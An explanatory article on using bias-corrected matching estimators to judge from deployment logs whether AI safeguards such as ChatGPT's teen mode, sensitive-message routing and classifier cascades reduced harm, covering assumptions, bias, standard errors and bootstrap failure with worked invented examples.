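# Bias-corrected matching for judging whether an AI safeguard reduced harm, from deployment logs without randomisation

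## The question and the assumptions behind any answer

Bias-corrected matching is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an intervention that was not assigned at random. The economists Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens developed it, and it is not specific to AI. Here the intervention is a safeguard, meaning anything intended to reduce harm from an AI system in use, such as a filter on replies or a restricted mode for teenagers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has such a teen mode, which is on for some accounts and off for others. Suppose OpenAI wants to use its deployment logs (the records it keeps of messages, accounts, model versions, flags and scores) to find out whether the mode reduced harm, and for which users.

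Accounts with the safeguard on differ from the rest in many ways that bear on harm, such as the user's age, so subtracting one group's rate of harm from the other's does not isolate the safeguard's effect. Matching instead compares each account with similar accounts from the other group, and the bias correction uses a regression to adjust for the remaining differences. How far to trust the result depends on how the safeguard came to be on, and on assumptions that can be only partly checked against the logs.

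### How a safeguard comes to be on for part of the traffic

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. When the model is unsure or information is missing, the account gets the safer teen version. An adult wrongly placed in that version can leave it by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. Once Persona has verified an age, OpenAI stops running predictions on that account. Predictions can change, so an account may start in the adult version and later move to the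 teen version.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI made the restricted experience a named product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this mode if their estimated age is under 18 or they state an age from 13 to 17. The mode adds protections around self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, along with study tools, break reminders and extra notifications for parents who have linked their account to their child's. It combines classifiers and prompts with changes to the settings and interface. It is not a new app or model, as the American non-profit Common Sense Media notes in its risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI turned the mode on for teen accounts gradually. Comparing accounts with the mode on and off therefore gives the effect of all these changes together, not the effect of each one.

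ChatGPT's age detection makes errors in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported adults stuck in teen mode. Testers at Common Sense Media checked for the opposite error by posing as young adolescents for seven days on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts on middle-school homework, puberty and locker combinations. No account switched to teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, listed the detection of users with a false age among the open questions at launch. How often the system misses real teenagers is not public. Whatever the rate, the on-group (the logged cases with the safeguard on) contains some adults, and the off-group very probably contains teenagers.

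Common Sense Media also treated the August launch as a natural experiment. Its testers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts from 13 July to 17 August and again from 25 August to 28 September, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. On those 201, the share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that brought in a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The overall ten-point drop in hotline referrals does not show how much the change varied by topic. The share fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts.

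This test can't separate the effect of the teen mode from the effect of any change to the underlying model between July and late September, a limitation noted in the assessment. It also scored replies to testers' scripts rather than measuring what happened to actual teenagers. Comparing real accounts that had the mode on with real accounts that had it off during the same weeks would address both problems, but the two groups would have differed to begin with.

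Other safeguards switch on for a single message. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Testing had begun by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the routing works message by message and that the switch is temporary. One conversation can therefore supply cases to both the treated and comparison groups. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* gives its headline figure for a later update that included such routing, and that figure describes replies rather than users.

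When a safeguard works by routing messages to another model, "off" means whichever model would otherwise have answered, and that model changes over time too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and announced GPT-5's retirement as well. An effect estimated from autumn 2025 logs would be based on a comparison of models that users can no longer choose.

Classifier cascades are even more selective. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic to catch attempts to extract dangerous information. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange between user and model, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a second classifier, which is more accurate but takes more compute. A flag at the first stage leads to a closer check rather than a refusal, so the designers could let it flag generously, and about 10%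 of traffic goes on to the second stage. If the safeguard being judged is the second classifier, the on-group is the most suspicious tenth of the traffic and the off-group is everything else.

Teen mode, routing and cascades all apply safeguards where the developer expects harm, so an effective safeguard can easily seem to cause harm in a raw comparison of cases with and without it.

### Potential outcomes and the effects to be estimated

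Statisticians define "reduced harm" using potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to data without randomisation in the 1970s. For account $i$, let $D_i = 1$ if the teen mode is on and $D_i = 0$ if it is off. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the harm that would occur with the mode on, and $Y_i(0)$ the harm that would occur with it off. Harm could, for example, equal 1 if a reviewer confirms a dangerous reply within the month and 0 otherwise. The effect of the mode on this account is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$.

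Nobody ever sees that difference. *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* (2024), a theoretical paper on the Abadie–Imbens method, writes the data for each case as

$$O_i = (X_i, D_i, Y_i), \qquad Y_i = Y_i(D_i),$$

where $X_i$ stands for the covariates: recorded features of the case, fixed before the safeguard acts, such as the age of the account or its usual hours of use. The log holds one potential outcome per case, and the other is missing for good.

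In a bench test, an evaluator can send the same prompt through a system with and without a safeguard. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, evaluates an external filter called Jev on standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts. In deployment, a teenager who spent September in teen mode can't also have spent it in the adult version, so the logs contain only one of the two outcomes needed for the comparison.

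Single effects are out of reach, but averages may not be. The average effect over all cases is

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

It answers what would happen if the developer moved from having the mode off everywhere to having it on everywhere. For a teen mode that is a slightly odd question, since nobody proposes to put every adult in it. The effect on the on-group is often closer to what the developer wants:

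$$\tau_{\text{on}} = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1].$$

This is the harm the mode prevented, or caused, among the accounts that actually had it. The question "for whom?" calls for the segment effect, which the literature names the group average treatment effect. With $G$ a label computed from the covariates, for example whether a parent had linked an account before the mode came on,

$$\tau_g = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid G = g].$$

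With harm coded this way, a negative number means that the safeguard helped.

These effects can differ a good deal from one another and from the raw comparison. The following invented example has 20,000 accounts, and only hours of use affect both placement and harm.

| | Late-night accounts | Other accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the mode on | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate with the mode on | 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
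| Number with the mode off | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate with the mode off | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| On minus off, in percentage points | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The mode lowers harm in both segments, yet the raw difference is an increase of 1.5 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, begins with reversals of this kind under the name of the Yule–Simpson paradox. Half of all accounts are late-night ones, so the average effect is −0.75 points. In the on-group the share is 80%, so the effect there is −0.9. The raw difference equals the effect on the on-group plus a term for how the groups would have differed with the mode off:

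$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = \tau_{\text{on}} + \big(E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0]\big).$$

Without the mode, harm would have been 4.2% in the on-group and 1.8% in the off-group. That 2.4-point gap outweighs the mode's 0.9-point benefit, so the raw difference between the groups is a misleading +1.5 points. Any adjustment method is meant to remove this gap, which is the term in the large brackets.

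### The three assumptions

The probability that a case with given covariates has the safeguard on is its propensity score:

$$e(x) = P(D = 1 \mid X = x).$$

In the invented example, the propensity score is 0.8 for late-night accounts and 0.2 for the others. In a real deployment, it is the probability that the rule switches the safeguard on, given only the covariates the analyst has.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that carries most of the weight:

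$$\big(Y(0), Y(1)\big) \perp D \mid X.$$

Matching assumes that, among cases with equal covariates, whether the safeguard was on is unrelated to the harm that would occur with it on or off. Two accounts with the same history, hours and topics may be in different groups, but only for reasons that have no bearing on harm. Assigning the safeguard by coin toss would guarantee this. Without randomisation, we can't verify it from a log, because it depends partly on the harm that the on-group would have suffered with the safeguard off, which the log doesn't contain.

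Overlap requires that at every covariate value there is some chance of being on and some chance of being off:

$$0 < e(x) < 1 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Where overlap fails, there are no comparable exchanges to match. For example, if the covariates include the score a cascade uses to decide which exchanges to escalate, the safeguard is on for every exchange above the threshold and off for every exchange below it. An analyst can examine overlap in the data, unlike unconfoundedness, by counting the exchanges with the safeguard on and off at each covariate value.

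Adding covariates usually makes unconfoundedness more plausible, because fewer relevant differences go unrecorded, but it makes overlap harder to achieve. The cases are divided into smaller groups, many of which end up containing only cases with the safeguard or only cases without it. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) notes that exact matching, which pairs only cases with identical covariates, can use just a few covariates, typically binary ones, before overlap fails. Methods that accept near matches or use regression can include more covariates, but they must correctly account for how harm varies between cases that are similar but not identical.

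The remaining assumption, no interference, is easy to forget. Writing $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for the switch settings of all $n$ cases, it requires

$$Y_i(d_1, \dots, d_n) = Y_i(d_i).$$

The notation $Y_i(1)$ assumes that the harm in one case depends only on that case's own setting. This assumption fails if the mode refuses a teenager on one account and the teenager asks again on an older sibling's. It almost always fails in message-level routing, because a more careful reply to one message changes what the user writes next. Treating the conversation or the account as the case removes much of this problem.

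Together the assumptions turn a question about unseen outcomes into one about logged ones. For cases with covariates $x$,

$$E[Y(1) \mid X = x] = E[Y(1) \mid D = 1, X = x] = E[Y \mid D = 1, X = x].$$

The first equality is unconfoundedness. The second holds because the logged harm of an on-case is its $Y(1)$, which is well defined only without interference. Overlap ensures that there are on-cases at $x$ to average over. The same steps for $Y(0)$ give

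$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x] = E[Y \mid D=1, X=x] - E[Y \mid D=0, X=x],$$

and everything on the right is in the log. Averaging this difference over the covariates of all cases yields $\tau$, over those of the on-group $\tau_{\text{on}}$, and over those of a segment $\tau_g$. The effect on the on-group needs somewhat less than the others, because only $Y(0)$ is missing there: it is enough that $Y(0)$ is unrelated to $D$ given $X$, and that every kind of case in the on-group also turns up in the off-group.

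### Two views of what logs can show

On one view, logged data can be adjusted well enough to guide decisions. The developer wrote the switch-on rule and so knows what went into it, the logs are rich and very large, and no user has to go without protection for the sake of a study. freeCodeCamp's *Product Experimentation with Propensity Scores*, a tutorial for data scientists, expresses the usual hope that if users who opted in to a feature and those who did not are reweighted or rematched until they look alike on what was recorded, comparing them approximates a randomised experiment. Its demonstration uses 50,000 synthetic users with a known true effect, which tests the arithmetic but not whether real users meet the assumptions. On the other view, only a designed comparison is convincing, because people and risk signals sort cases into groups for reasons that the covariates do not capture.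 One such design is a holdout, in which the developer withholds the change from a randomly chosen share of traffic. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* illustrates the sorting problem with users who see no friend suggestions on a social network. Those who never received any may drift away because they have too few friends, whereas those who opted out may have done so because they already had enough.

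The disagreement is about whether something outside the covariates affects both whether the safeguard is on and whether harm occurs, and how large its influence is. No published study appears to have applied bias-corrected matching to an AI safeguard, so neither side can yet cite results from this kind of data.

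## The case for adjusting logged data: how bias-corrected matching works

We assume for now that unconfoundedness holds. Matching fills in each account's missing outcome directly from the outcomes of the most similar accounts in the other group, so an analyst can check afterwards which accounts were matched to which.

Similar accounts are seldom identical, and the remaining differences can distort the answer even in a very large log. Abadie and Imbens worked out how large that distortion can be and how a regression can remove most of it. Donald Rubin had proposed adjusting matched comparisons by regression in 1973, and Dana Quade took up the idea in 1982. Both used linear adjustments and used each comparison case only once. Abadie and Imbens allowed cases to be reused and supplied the large-sample theory and the standard errors.

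### From nearest cases to an estimate

The simple version, without any correction, has four steps:

1. Choose the covariates and a distance that measures how far apart two cases are.
2. For each case, find the $M$ nearest cases in the other group. $M$ is usually small, and the same case may serve as a match many times.
3. Average the harm in those $M$ cases and use the result as the missing outcome.
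4. Subtract the off-outcome from the on-outcome for each case, and average the differences.

In the notation of Abadie and Imbens (2002), in *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, $J_M(i)$ is the set of matches for case $i$. For a case with the safeguard on, the filled-in outcome is

$$\hat Y_i(0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in J_M(i)} Y_j,$$

and with $N_{\text{on}}$ cases in the on-group, the estimated effect on that group is

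$$\hat\tau_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{on}}}\sum_{i:\,D_i=1}\big(Y_i - \hat Y_i(0)\big).$$

To estimate the average effect over all cases, the analyst also fills in $\hat Y_i(1)$ for each off-case from its nearest on-cases, then averages over every case.

Allowing cases to be matched more than once matters a good deal with safeguards. In the previous section's invented example, 8,000 late-night accounts had teen mode on and only 2,000 had it off. If each off-account could be used only once, 6,000 of the late-night on-accounts would have to be matched to daytime accounts. With reuse, all 8,000 get a late-night match, and each late-night off-account is used four times on average. Reuse also increases the variance, because the estimate then depends more on a few accounts.

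A smaller invented example shows the arithmetic. It has five accounts and one covariate, a risk score that the developer recorded before the safeguard could act.

| Account | Safeguard | Risk score | Harm per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | 0.2 | 4 |
| B | off | 0.4 | 8 |
| C | off | 0.5 | 10 |
| D | on | 0.6 | 9 |
| E | on | 0.7 | 10 |

Mean harm is 9.5 in the on-group and 7.3 in the off-group, so the raw difference is +2.2 and the safeguard looks harmful. With one match per account, D and E are both matched to C, the nearest off-account. The differences are $9 - 10 = -1$ and $10 - 10 = 0$, so the matching estimate is −0.5, which reverses the sign. But C has a lower risk score than D or E, and harm rises steeply with the score among the off-accounts. C's harm is therefore probably lower than the harm D and E would have had with the safeguard off.

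### The bias that near matches leave

The size of that error follows from a short derivation. Let $\mu_0(x) = E[Y(0) \mid X = x]$ be the average harm at covariate value $x$ with the safeguard off, and $\mu_1(x)$ the average with it on. Hold everyone's covariates and switch settings fixed. Under unconfoundedness, an on-case $i$ has average harm $\mu_1(X_i)$ and its match $j$ has average harm $\mu_0(X_j)$. The expected difference between them is

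$$\mu_1(X_i) - \mu_0(X_j) = \big[\mu_1(X_i) - \mu_0(X_i)\big] + \big[\mu_0(X_i) - \mu_0(X_j)\big].$$

The first bracket is the safeguard's effect at $X_i$, which is what the developer wants. The second is there only because the match has different covariates. Averaging it over matches and on-cases gives the conditional bias of simple matching:

$$B_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{on}}}\sum_{i:\,D_i=1}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in J_M(i)}\big[\mu_0(X_i) - \mu_0(X_j)\big].$$

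In the example, harm in the three off-accounts is exactly 20 times the risk score. If that pattern held at higher risk scores, D would have had 12 harmful replies per 1,000 messages without the safeguard, and E would have had 14. Matching used C's figure of 10 for both. The bias would be the average of 2 and 4, or +3, which is much larger than the estimate.

A bigger log contains closer matches, which quickly removes this problem when there is one covariate but hardly reduces it when there are many, even for a developer with millions of accounts. If $\mu_0$ is smooth, the bias for one pair is roughly the slope of $\mu_0$ times the distance between the two cases, so how fast the bias shrinks depends on how fast that distance falls as the log grows. Suppose $N$ cases are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 and $k$ dimensions, one for each continuous covariate. Each case has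 a share $1/N$ of the volume. A small cube of that volume has sides of length $N^{-1/k}$, and the nearest neighbour is typically about that far away. The conditional bias shrinks at the same rate.

Random variation in the estimate shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$, which is 0.001 for a log of a million cases. The table gives the corresponding figures for the distance.

| Continuous covariates ($k$) | $N^{-1/k}$ for $N$ = 1,000,000 | Growth in the log needed to halve the distance |
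|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2 times |
| 4 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 20 | 0.5 | about 1,000,000 times |

These are orders of magnitude, and the actual bias also depends on how strongly harm varies with the covariates. With one covariate, the bias is far smaller than the random error and an analyst can ignore it, but with two it is of the same order. With three or more, it can exceed the random error, and a confidence interval around the simple estimate may then be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The estimate still converges to the truth for any $k$, but at $k = 20$ no developer will have enough traffic to benefit.

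The rate $N^{-1/k}$ is an upper limit, and the position is often somewhat better. Some matches lie to one side of a case and some to the other, so part of the error cancels. In Abadie and Imbens's calculation, the bias averaged over repeated samples falls at the rate $N^{-2/k}$, which for a million cases is 0.001 with four covariates but still 0.25 with twenty. Covariates that take only a few values, such as whether a parent has linked an account, do not count towards $k$, because a large enough log contains exact matches on them. (In a smaller log they can cause the same trouble as continuous ones.)

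Matching bias also tends to be smaller when a safeguard is rarely used, because there are many off-cases from which to match each on-case. For the effect on the on-group, the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the on-group grows more slowly than the off-group's size raised to the power $2/k$, where $k$ is the number of covariates. As a rough guide, with a million off-cases this limit is 1,000 on-cases for four covariates and 4 for twenty. The second classifier in Anthropic's cascade receives about a tenth of traffic, which is far too much to meet this condition.

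Matching on several continuous covariates can introduce a bias of the same order even when assignment is random. In that case the two groups have the same distribution of covariates, and a plain difference in means would be unbiased.

### Correcting each match with an outcome model

The correction adds one term. The analyst fits an outcome model to the off-group, a regression $\hat\mu_0(x)$ that predicts harm from the covariates, and uses it to move each match's outcome to the covariate values of the case it stands in for:

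$$\tilde Y_i(0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in J_M(i)}\big[Y_j + \hat\mu_0(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_j)\big].$$

The corrected estimate of the effect on the on-group is

$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{bc}}_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{on}}}\sum_{i:\,D_i=1}\big(Y_i - \tilde Y_i(0)\big).$$

Estimating the average effect over all cases also requires matches for the off-cases. A second outcome model, fitted to the on-group, corrects these matches in the same way.

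The regression enters only as a difference between two predictions. Let $r(x) = \mu_0(x) - \hat\mu_0(x)$ be the model's error at $x$. Treating the fitted model as given, the bias left in one pair after correction is

$$\big[\mu_0(X_i) - \mu_0(X_j)\big] - \big[\hat\mu_0(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_j)\big] = r(X_i) - r(X_j).$$

A close match or an accurate model is enough to keep the bias small. When the match is close, even a poor model makes nearly the same error at both points, so the errors cancel. An accurate model has near-zero error at both points, even if the match is distant. A model that is too high by the same amount everywhere adds no bias, because only its slope affects the correction. The remaining bias is roughly the error in the slope times the distance between the matched points. For example, if harm rises by 20 per unit of risk score, the fitted slope is 15 and the match is 0.1 away,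 then simple matching is off by 2 and the corrected version by 0.5.

Regression alone lacks this protection. If an analyst skipped the matching and filled in $\hat\mu_0(X_i)$ directly, the bias would be $r(X_i)$, with no second error to offset it. The model would have to correctly predict the level of harm without the safeguard for every on-case, whereas with matching it only has to predict how that level differs between the case and its nearest neighbour.

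For the five accounts, the outcome model is the line through A, B and C, $\hat\mu_0(x) = 20x$. C's harm of 10 is adjusted to $10 + (12 - 10) = 12$ when C is matched to D, and to $10 + (14 - 10) = 14$ when it is matched to E. Subtracting these adjusted values from the harms for D and E gives $9 - 12 = -3$ and $10 - 14 = -4$, so the corrected estimate is their average, −3.5. The earlier estimates from the same data were +2.2 and −0.5.

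The last figure, −3.5, relies on harm rates that nobody observed, although it looks like the most careful estimate. Both on-accounts have risk scores above 0.5 and no off-account does, so the correction extends the line into a region with no off-accounts. If harm without the safeguard levels off at 10 once the score passes 0.5, the true effect is −0.5, as simple matching estimated, and the correction overstates the reduction by three harmful replies per 1,000 messages. If harm instead rises faster than the line above 0.5, −3.5 understates the reduction. We cannot tell which is true from the five accounts. This is a failure of overlap, and it is easy to miss in a regression because the software returns a number whether or not there are any data nearby.

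Varying the number of matches gives the following estimates.

| Matches per case ($M$) | Simple matching | With bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | +2.2 | −3.5 |

Each extra match is further away and less risky, so the simple estimate rises until it equals the raw difference when all three off-accounts are used. The corrected estimate stays the same because the off-accounts lie exactly on the line. Abadie and Imbens found a similar contrast in job-training data, where simple matching was very sensitive to $M$ and the correction removed that sensitivity. Such stability is reassuring when overlap is good. Here it arises only because every version uses the same straight line, and all of them would be wrong if the line bent at 0.5.

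One way to limit long extrapolations is to fit the outcome model only to cases used as matches, giving more weight to those used more often. Abadie, Drukker and colleagues (2004), in *Implementing matching estimators for average treatment effects in Stata*, recommend this because off-cases unlike anything in the on-group can otherwise distort the regression in the range where the matches lie. In the five-account example with $M = 1$, the rule would leave only C, and a slope can't be fitted to a single point, so the calculation would stop, which is arguably the right outcome.

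Abadie and Imbens (2002) prove that, in very large samples, the correction makes the remaining bias negligible relative to the random error, however many covariates there are, without raising the variance. The proof uses a flexible regression whose number of terms grows with the log but stays below $N^{2/(3k+4k^2)}$, for $N$ cases and $k$ covariates. With a million cases and one covariate, this allows about 50 terms. With four covariates, it allows fewer than two, when even a straight-line model needs five. The theorem therefore does not cover any regression that a developer would actually run on four covariates.

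In practice nearly everyone uses a linear regression, and the support for this comes from simulations. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, report that a simple version of the estimator did well against both plain matching and plain regression on data modelled on a job-training programme. Outcomes in an AI system's logs may change more abruptly with the covariates than earnings do, for instance where a risk score crosses another filter's threshold. An analyst who knows of such a threshold can add it to the outcome model or match only cases on the same side of it.

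### Choosing the distance and the number of matches

Matching has fewer settings than most alternatives, but two of them can change the answer. The first is the distance, which has the general form

$$\lVert x - z\rVert_V = \sqrt{(x-z)^{\top} V (x-z)},$$

where the matrix $V$ determines how much each covariate counts. Without any rescaling, a one-day difference in account age would count as much as the entire range of a risk score that runs from 0 to 1. The Stata command that Abadie and colleagues describe, called nnmatch, therefore divides each squared difference by that covariate's variance by default. It also offers the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations. If a log holds three risk scores that mostly rise and fall together, the default counts nearly the same difference three times, while the Mahalanobis distance discounts the repetition.

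Neither distance reflects how strongly a covariate predicts harm. A weak predictor with a wide spread counts as much as a strong predictor, and each weak predictor added makes the matches less close on the strong ones. Analysts with reason to set the weights themselves can give the command a custom $V$.

Matched cases should agree exactly on some covariates, such as model version, because the effect of a model change could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. When the user asks for exact matching on a covariate, nnmatch gives it 1,000 times the usual weight and then reports what percentage of the matches are exact. It also includes all cases that tie for nearest, so the number of matches can exceed $M$. Ties will be common in logs where many covariates are counts or yes/no flags.

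The second setting is $M$, the number of matches for each case. Using more matches averages out more noise but brings in less similar cases. With a single continuous covariate, Abadie and Imbens show that the variance of simple matching exceeds the lowest achievable variance by at most a fraction $1/(2M)$. This limit is 50% for one match, 12.5% for four and 10% for five, so most of the gain in precision comes from the first few matches. Abadie and colleagues mostly use four, which had done well in simulations. The choice can change the estimate substantially. In one of their job-training samples, going from four matches to one cut the estimated gain in annual earnings from $1,995 to $1,223, and they do not claim to know which figure is more reliable. A developer who reports an estimate for a safeguard should fix $M$ in advance or show the results for several values.

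The outcome model can use different covariates from the matching. An analyst could match on the three or four features that best predict harm, which keeps $k$ low, and add twenty more to the regression. This is a sensible compromise, but it weakens the either-or protection. A case and its match may be far apart on a covariate left out of the matching, so the outcome model has to adjust for that covariate correctly.

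Another way to keep $k$ low is to match on the propensity score alone. The score is a single number, and under unconfoundedness, cases with equal scores are comparable on average. The difficulty is then getting the score right, because the analyst usually has to estimate it. Abadie and Imbens (2016), in *Matching on the Estimated Propensity Score*, prove that estimating the score changes the variance of the final result, and they derive the adjustment. Standard errors that treat the estimated score as the true one are therefore generally wrong.

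The original authors released Stata and Matlab code. Usefully, nnmatch can save a file that lists every case beside its matches, with the distance between them and how many times each case was used as a match. That file is the best place to spot a problem like the one in the five-account example. If on-cases with high risk scores all share a handful of distant matches, their corrected estimate comes mostly from the regression.

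### Standard errors and the failure of the ordinary bootstrap

An estimate of −3.5 means little without some idea of how much it would vary by chance. For matching, that depends on how often each case serves as a match. Let $w_i$ be the number of times off-case $i$ serves, divided by $M$. The simple estimate of the effect on the on-group is then a weighted sum,

$$\hat\tau_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{on}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[D_i - (1-D_i)\,w_i\big]\,Y_i,$$

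and, with covariates and switch settings held fixed, its variance is

$$V_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{on}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[D_i - (1-D_i)\,w_i\big]^2\,\sigma_i^2.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of harm among cases with the same covariates and switch setting as case $i$. Because the formula squares the weights, reusing a match raises the total. In the five-account example, C is matched twice. If every account has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the total is $(1 + 1 + 4)\sigma^2/4 = 1.5\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for two separate matches.

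To estimate $\sigma_i^2$, Abadie and Imbens use matching again, this time within a group. They pair each on-case with its nearest on-case and each off-case with its nearest off-case, and take half the squared difference in harm:

$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Y_i - Y_{\ell(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the nearest case with the same switch setting. Two cases with the same covariates and the same setting differ only by noise, and the expected square of their difference is twice the noise variance. Any single $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is very unreliable, but the errors average out over the whole log, and the variance estimate for the effect converges to the right value. The bias correction leaves the form of this estimate unchanged.

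The formula measures uncertainty about the effect on the accounts in the log. That suits a developer asking whether teen mode reduced harm among the teenagers who had it in September. Predicting the effect on another set of teenagers from the same population is more uncertain because the effect varies between users, and Abadie and colleagues give a second formula for that case. Both formulas assume that the cases are independent draws. Messages from the same account are not independent, so an analyst who matches messages and ignores this will usually report too small a standard error. Neither formula allows for a hidden difference between the groups, so in a log of millions of cases the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true effect.

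The bootstrap, the most common general-purpose way of getting a standard error, is not valid in general for matching with a fixed $M$, as Abadie and Imbens (2008) proved in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*. It draws cases at random from the log, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the estimate. It repeats this many times and measures the spread of the estimates. This procedure fails even with a single continuous covariate, where the bias is negligible and the estimate itself behaves well.

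This happens because resampling changes which cases are matched. A resample leaves out about 37% of the off-cases and repeats many of the others, so an on-case's nearest neighbour is often missing and another off-case replaces it. How often each case is used as a match therefore follows a different distribution in the resamples than in the log, and the variance depends on that distribution. A larger log does not remove the discrepancy. The bootstrap relies on small changes in the sample producing small changes in the result, as they do for most estimators. Matching lacks this smoothness because a tiny shift in one covariate can replace one match with another that had a quite different outcome. Abadie and Imbens (2006) say in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* that this lack of smoothness may be part of why matching went so long without a formal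 theory.

In the working paper that preceded the 2008 article, Abadie and Imbens (2006) worked through a case simple enough to solve exactly. The covariate is uniform between 0 and 1, every case has the same chance of treatment, the treated outcome is a constant and the untreated outcome is pure noise. With $\alpha$ treated cases per untreated case, the true variance multiplied by the number of treated cases tends to $1 + 1.5\alpha$, while the average bootstrap variance, scaled the same way, tends to about $1.74 + 1.24\alpha$. The bootstrap variance is therefore 74% too large when treatment is rare, 19% too large when the groups are equal in size, and 17% too small when nearly every case is treated. They then simulated 10,000 datasets for each of several group sizes and counted how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true effect.

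| Untreated cases | Treated cases | Coverage with the Abadie–Imbens variance | Coverage with the ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 87% |

These errors are modest, though the paper warns that they could be larger with other data. In a case like this, bootstrap intervals would be too wide for a filter that acts on a small share of traffic, so the developer might dismiss a real reduction in harm as noise. They would be too narrow for a safeguard that covers almost everyone, and the developer might then mistake noise for an effect. Drawing more resamples does not help, since raising the number from 100 to 1,000 in the design with equal groups changed coverage by at most 0.3 percentage points.

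The bootstrap is also slower. A direct search compares every on-case with every off-case, so 100,000 on-accounts and 900,000 off-accounts require 90 billion distances, and the search is repeated for every resample. Faster search methods compute fewer distances but must still be rerun each time. The Abadie–Imbens variance needs only one further round of matching, within the on-group and within the off-group.

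Analysts who still prefer resampling have valid options. Subsampling draws samples much smaller than the log, without replacement, then rescales the spread of the estimates. Abadie and Imbens call it a sound alternative. *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects* (2015) develops a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps the original matches and resamples the components of the estimate, including the regression residuals. This method includes the bias correction, so it works with several covariates, and in simulations it compared well with the usual normal approximation. *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* proves that the ordinary bootstrap becomes valid if $M$ grows with the size of the log. It does not establish how quickly the approximation improves, but *Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation for Matching-based Average Treatment Effect Estimators*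 (2024) derives such rates for a different bootstrap procedure.

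## The case for adjusting logged data: double robustness

An analyst rarely knows whether the outcome model is right, and matches are seldom close when there are many covariates. A doubly robust estimate helps here because it converges to the true effect if either the outcome model or the propensity score model is right, as long as unconfoundedness and overlap hold. Bias-corrected matching has this property, although Abadie and Imbens never pointed it out. The reason is easiest to see in an older estimator that combines the two models explicitly.

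### Combining an outcome model with a propensity score

Suppose the developer wants to estimate what the harm rate would be if every account had teen mode on. Regression fits an outcome model $\hat\mu_1(x)$ to the on-group and averages its predictions over all accounts. Inverse-probability weighting instead uses the logged harm in the on-group, counting each account $1/\hat e(x)$ times, where $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated propensity score. If a quarter of the accounts with a given $x$ have the mode on, each of those counts four times. Regression needs a correct outcome model, and weighting needs a correct propensity score.

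The augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator starts from regression and applies the weights only to what regression got wrong. Let $R_i$ be the residual of case $i$, meaning its logged harm minus the harm that its own group's outcome model predicts. Then

$$\hat\tau_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i)\big] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{D_i}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{1-D_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right]R_i.$$

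*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces the idea to survey statisticians, who proposed it in 1976 for samples with known selection probabilities. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao independently developed a more general version in 1994.

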